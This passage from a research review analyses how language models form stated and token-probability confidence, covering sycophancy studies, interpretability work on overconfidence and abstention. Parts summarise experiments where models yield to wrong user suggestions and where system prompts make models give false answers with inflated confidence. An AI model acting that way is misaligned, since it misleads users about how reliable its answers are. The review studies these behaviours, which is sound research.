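Few steering experiments recorded both stated and token-probability confidence. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, recorded both for four open models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen2 72B, that predicted how conversations would end. They had a simulated user suggest an outcome and compared Brier scores with and without the suggestion. They measured token confidence with a plain prompt and with a prompt that also asked for a confidence score.

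When every suggestion was wrong, the Brier score improved by 9.9 percentage points for token confidence from the plain prompt, 7.0 for token confidence from the prompt with the confidence question, and 7.6 for stated confidence. The choice of prompt for token confidence made a larger difference than the choice between stated and token confidence. Llama's accuracy fell by 45 points under wrong suggestions, so many answers had changed, and the researchers refitted the conversion from raw scores to probabilities each time. The improvements therefore don't show that the models resisted the user, or how far either kind of confidence moved on answers that stayed the same.

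In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash five system prompts. Some asked for a false answer, and one of these also told the model to "report the highest confidence you can justify". The models reported separately how likely the answer was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. Further prompting easily raised the reported firmness of deceptive answers but changed the reported likelihood less. A single confidence number could mix the two, so a demand for certainty might raise that number without changing how likely the model says the answer is to be correct.

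Asad and colleagues' main token measure averages the probability of every token in the reply, including the reasoning and the confidence reports themselves. In a 500-token reply, raising the probability of a one-token answer from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise that average by only 0.0008. The answers also differed between system prompts. In another test, Asad and colleagues held the answers fixed by having the model judge a finished answer without the instruction that had produced it. The low likelihood it reported for deceptive answers largely persisted. That test used stated confidence and the probability of the token "True", not the probability of the answer's own tokens.

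With the studies from earlier sections, the record for both readings is:

| Study | Pressing text | What it lacks for a fixed-answer comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks | The change in token confidence, and matching of answers |
| Sicilia and colleagues | An answer suggested by the user | The change in each reading, and matching of answers |
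| Asad and colleagues | A demand for maximum certainty | The same answers under each system prompt, and a main token measure limited to the answer |
| Bakman and colleagues | A demand for confidence | The change in each reading, and matching of answers |

Xia and colleagues came closer to comparing the two measures on the same answer, but their rewordings did not pressure the model. They found that token confidence varied more than stated confidence, which is further evidence against treating token confidence as a steady baseline.

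Most of the other experiments measured only one kind of confidence. Obadinma and Zhu measured stated confidence under commands and edited prompts, and Huang and colleagues measured it during persuasion. Tan and colleagues, Mammen and colleagues, Bajaj and Tiganj, and Kumaran and colleagues used the probabilities of answer options. Comparing a stated shift from one study with a token-probability shift from another would not show how far the two measures diverge, because the models, questions and prompts all differ.

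## Studies of where the stated number comes from

A model usually writes its answer before its confidence number. It computes the number from all the preceding text, including the finished answer and any praise or command in the prompt, so the number can change even when the answer does not. This is also consistent with the weak correlation between stated and token confidence on individual questions. Researchers have altered models' internal activations and measured how the number changed to find out which parts of this later computation affect it.

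### An assessment stored just after the answer

The later computation can draw on information from earlier in the prompt. In the experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 27B read a trivia question and its own answer, followed by a line break, instructions for rating confidence and a final colon. Information about confidence was already present at the line break, before the model had read the instructions.

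The researchers copied the activations at the line break from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The high rating fell, although the text of that question and its answer had not changed. Copying in the other direction raised the low rating.

They also blocked attention, which lets the computation at one token use information from earlier tokens. When the final colon could not draw directly on the question or answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control that blocked an unimportant token. When it could not draw on the line break, about 21% changed. The model therefore seems to look up an assessment stored at the line break. Most ratings still did not change, so the information must also reach the colon by other routes.

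The stored assessment contains information beyond token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

Later text doesn't affect earlier activations, so praise after the answer can change how the model later uses the assessment stored at the line break, but not the assessment itself. Praise before the question could change both.

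### Components that push the number up

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that make its stated confidence too high. They had two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer factual questions from three sets and, in a second step, rate their confidence from 0 to 99.

The researchers took questions that the model had got wrong and replaced its answer with the right one, leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. They measured the effect with the logits at the point where the rating begins:

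$$L = \text{mean logit of high ratings} - \text{mean logit of low ratings}$$

The high ratings were six numbers from 70 to 99, and the low ratings were six numbers from 0 to 30. A larger L means a stronger preference for high numbers. The correlation between changes in L and changes in stated confidence was 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

For the main search, the researchers kept only the questions on which the right answer sharply lowered L, meaning the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one. They then estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the difference. The components were attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP blocks, which process information at a single token.

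The most important components were mainly in the middle and later layers. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than 500,000, removed 74% to 79% of L. Eight of Qwen's top ten components and seven of Llama's were the same on all three question sets.

Zhao and colleagues next weakened the top ten components by subtracting part of their average contribution to overconfidence while the model wrote its rating. On one question set, this cut Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 and Llama's from 0.570 to 0.020. The model had already written its answers, so they stayed the same, and the experiment can't show whether these components also influence answers. In Qwen, only three of the top ten components for confidence were also in the top ten for recalling the answer, which suggests that the two computations are largely separate.

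Part of the fall in ECE comes simply from lowering very high numbers. For Llama, using a strength of 0.6 instead of 0.5 for the change lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, so the stronger change probably made the numbers less informative.

A further test on Qwen suggests that these components favour the answer the model originally chose and don't detect whether an answer is true. In one example, the model had wrongly given a man's occupation as "architect". The researchers replaced this with the right answer ("politician"), another accepted wording ("political leader"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") or an unrelated phrase ("board game"). Across the selected questions, the four kinds of replacement lowered L by similar amounts (8.50, 8.24, 7.71 and 8.68, in that order).

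That result may not apply to other questions, because the researchers had selected questions on which the right answer lowered confidence. For questions on which it raised confidence, the top ten components were all different from the first ten, so the model can respond to a right answer through other parts.

The researchers then repeated the search in Qwen with four wordings of the confidence question, again on one question set:

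| Confidence question | Change in L after inserting the right answer | Top ten components shared with the original wording |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | −7.07 | 10 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | −10.63 | 8 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | −3.75 | 7 |
| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | −3.35 | 6 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components are properties of the model rather than of one prompt. Most of them recurred across prompt wordings, but the change in L was three times as large with one wording as with another. None of the wordings praised or pressured the model.

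### Confidence as readiness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) proposes that stated confidence reflects commit-readiness, the model's "behavioural disposition to stand behind its answer". The stored assessment may therefore be about something other than correctness.

In the first phase of the experiment, a model answered a question and, in a separate call, stated its confidence. In the second, it saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain and say "I don't know". The model did not know about the second phase during the first. Kumaran compared how well confidence predicted the decision and how well it predicted correctness:

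$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered without reasoning first. Across two question sets, their median gap was 0.13 for confidence stated as a phrase and 0.02 for token confidence. Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, had a median gap of 0.16 for stated confidence. Stated confidence therefore predicted what the model would do better than it predicted whether the model was right.

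A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If the model abstains whenever the estimate falls below some threshold, the estimate will predict abstention very well even if it predicts correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could explain. In the models that did not reason first, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

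This rules out the idea that the remainder is extra, accurate evidence about the answer, but the remainder could still be a mistaken estimate of correctness. Suppose a model overrates all its answers about opera. It will state high confidence in them and commit to them, even though many are wrong. Its confidence will then predict whether it commits to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, even though the number is still an estimate of correctness. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate can still count as confidence, so the disagreement is partly about what to call the signal.

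Gemma 4's activations support the link with commitment. Activations just after the answer, before the model was given the option to abstain, predicted whether it would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94 and whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, the AUROC for abstention was only 0.68. Kumaran also isolated a direction in the activations that was associated with stated confidence but not with token confidence. Steering the model along that direction towards low confidence made it abstain more often.

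### Whether models use their confidence

The earlier study *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence affects decisions. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and rated their confidence in a separate call. They then answered the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything.

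The researchers added to Gemma's activations a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without this change, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. However, the researchers had built the direction by comparing the probability of the best answer with that of the abstain option, so a push along it could partly act on the abstain option directly rather than through confidence. The test also did not measure stated confidence.

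The evidence about stated confidence is correlational. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for token confidence, although it was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence and 58% in its token confidence. The researchers interpret both measures as partial readings of a richer internal signal.

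The prompt's wording also affected whether a model's confidence influenced its behaviour. In the last phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%.

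In both studies, stated confidence reflects an internal signal that is partly separate from token confidence and is connected to the decision to answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that this signal could help models detect their own errors, but the later study finds that the part specific to stated confidence carries almost no information about correctness.

Findings also conflict on where the signal forms. Kumaran and colleagues found much of it just before the answer, but in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, changing the activations at that point had no effect on stated confidence. Both studies used Gemma 3 27B, but Kumaran and colleagues gave it multiple-choice questions, while the other study used mainly trivia questions without options. This may explain the difference, because a model that sees the options can assess them before it chooses one.

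### Phrases in the model's own reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning becomes part of the text from which it computes confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) used regression to find phrases in the reasoning that were associated with high or low confidence. For example, "perhaps" on its own was associated with lower confidence in one model, while "option perhaps answer" was associated with higher confidence.

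The study mainly measured token confidence, using the probabilities of the answer options after the phrase "So, the answer is". A check using stated scores from 1 to 10 gave partly similar results. The two sets of phrase weights correlated at 0.34 to 0.68, depending on phrase length.

The researchers then told each model either to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence or to use them. The models wrote new reasoning and new answers each time, so this was not a fixed-answer comparison. The last two rows are the cases that Ozaki and colleagues report as failures:

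| Model | ECE: usual prompt | Phrases avoided | Phrases used | Accuracy (%): usual prompt | Phrases avoided | Phrases used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 62.7 | 63.0 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 75.9 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
| Nemotron 8B | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 51.0 | 55.3 | 49.6 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 79.5 | 73.4 | 71.4 |
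| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 78.3 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 27.4 | 50.1 | 29.7 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 66.0 | 65.4 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama | 0.245 | 0.079 | 0.267 | 62.0 | 25.1 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.121 | 0.146 | 0.148 | 38.2 | 28.2 | 24.0 |

Avoiding the phrases lowered ECE in six of the seven main models, though only slightly in some. Using the phrases lowered ECE in five of the seven and raised it in two. The table therefore doesn't support Ozaki and colleagues' claim that using the phrases made the models more overconfident, as they had expected.

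In the worst failure, avoiding the phrases cut DeepSeek-R1 Llama's ECE by two thirds, but its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Its accuracy was 0.251 and its ECE was 0.079, so its average confidence can't have been above 0.33. The model was well calibrated mainly because it was unsure of answers that were mostly wrong. Phi-4 mini had a low ECE for the same reason when it used the phrases. Llama 3.3 70B got worse on both measures under both instructions.

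Part of the improvement also came from a warning in the instruction that the phrases lead to overconfidence. Without that warning, ECE fell to 0.404 rather than 0.334 for Nemotron, and to 0.287 rather than 0.205 for Qwen2.5 72B. The warning is itself a cue about confidence, of the kind that a steering experiment would test.

The choice of phrases mattered somewhat. When the models had to avoid random phrases, ECE rose in all seven main models, by 0.003 to 0.073. But accuracy also fell by 2 to 47 points, so banning ordinary words can damage the reasoning.

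### Suggestibility and indifference to the answer

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) offers an explanation based on how models behave, without looking inside them. It links very high stated confidence to suggestibility, a model's tendency to accept claims it knows less about. Its method, DINCO, has the model produce alternative answers and rate each one separately.

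Suppose a model gives "Lyon" a confidence of 0.9 and, when asked separately, gives "Nice" and "Lille" 0.8 each. If only one can be right, the three numbers should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 2.5. Dividing by that total would lower the confidence in "Lyon" to 0.36. A model with reliable knowledge of the answer would give the alternatives low confidence, so the division would hardly change its number. On short factual questions and longer texts, DINCO did better than existing methods that need no outside resources.

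The other explanation is that stated confidence hardly depends on the answer. Zhao and colleagues cite *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2026) for this finding and describe their own results as consistent with it. But in Zhao and colleagues' results, replacing the model's answer with another one sharply lowered L, so the rating depended a good deal on which answer was present, though not on whether it was true.

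The results of Xia and colleagues and of Kim and Kang suggest a narrower version of this account, in which the stated number doesn't vary among plausible answers but does change when there is an obvious mismatch.

### What each account predicts for praise

None of these studies tested a prompt that praises the model. The predictions below are inferences from each account, on the assumption that praise raises the stated number at all:

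| Account | How praise would raise the number | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|---|
| Stored assessment | By changing the assessment or how the model later uses it | A larger rise when praise comes before the answer, if the stored assessment is what changes |
| Components that inflate the number | By strengthening the output of those components | A similar rise for right and wrong answers, which shrinks when the researcher weakens the components |
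| Commitment | By making the model readier to stand behind its answer | Fewer abstentions along with higher numbers, but no gain in accuracy |
| Phrases in the reasoning | By changing how the model words its reasoning | Little or no rise if the reasoning text stays the same |
| Suggestibility | By making the model readier to accept claims | The largest rises on unfamiliar subjects, including for rival answers |
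| Indifference to the answer | By raising a general level of confidence | About the same rise whichever plausible answer the prompt contains |

Several of these accounts could be true at once. For example, late components might produce the number from a stored assessment that mostly concerns commitment. A rise in stated confidence that is the same for right and wrong answers would also fit more than one row.

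Zhang and colleagues' praise experiment can't distinguish between the accounts, because it did not separate familiar from unfamiliar questions or right answers from wrong ones. Mammen and colleagues came closer to a test inside the model when they found an "expertise" direction, but they studied how endorsements affect answers, not how praise affects stated confidence.

Researchers have not yet run such tests with praise in the prompt, so none of these accounts explains why praise would change the stated number. A direct test would hold the answer fixed, add either praise or an irrelevant remark of the same length, and record the model's stated number and its decision to commit. Researchers could then weaken the components identified by Zhao and colleagues and repeat the test, to see whether the extra rise from praise, compared with the irrelevant remark, depends on them. Weakening those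 components lowers the number even without praise, so a general fall in confidence would not show that the effect of praise depends on them.
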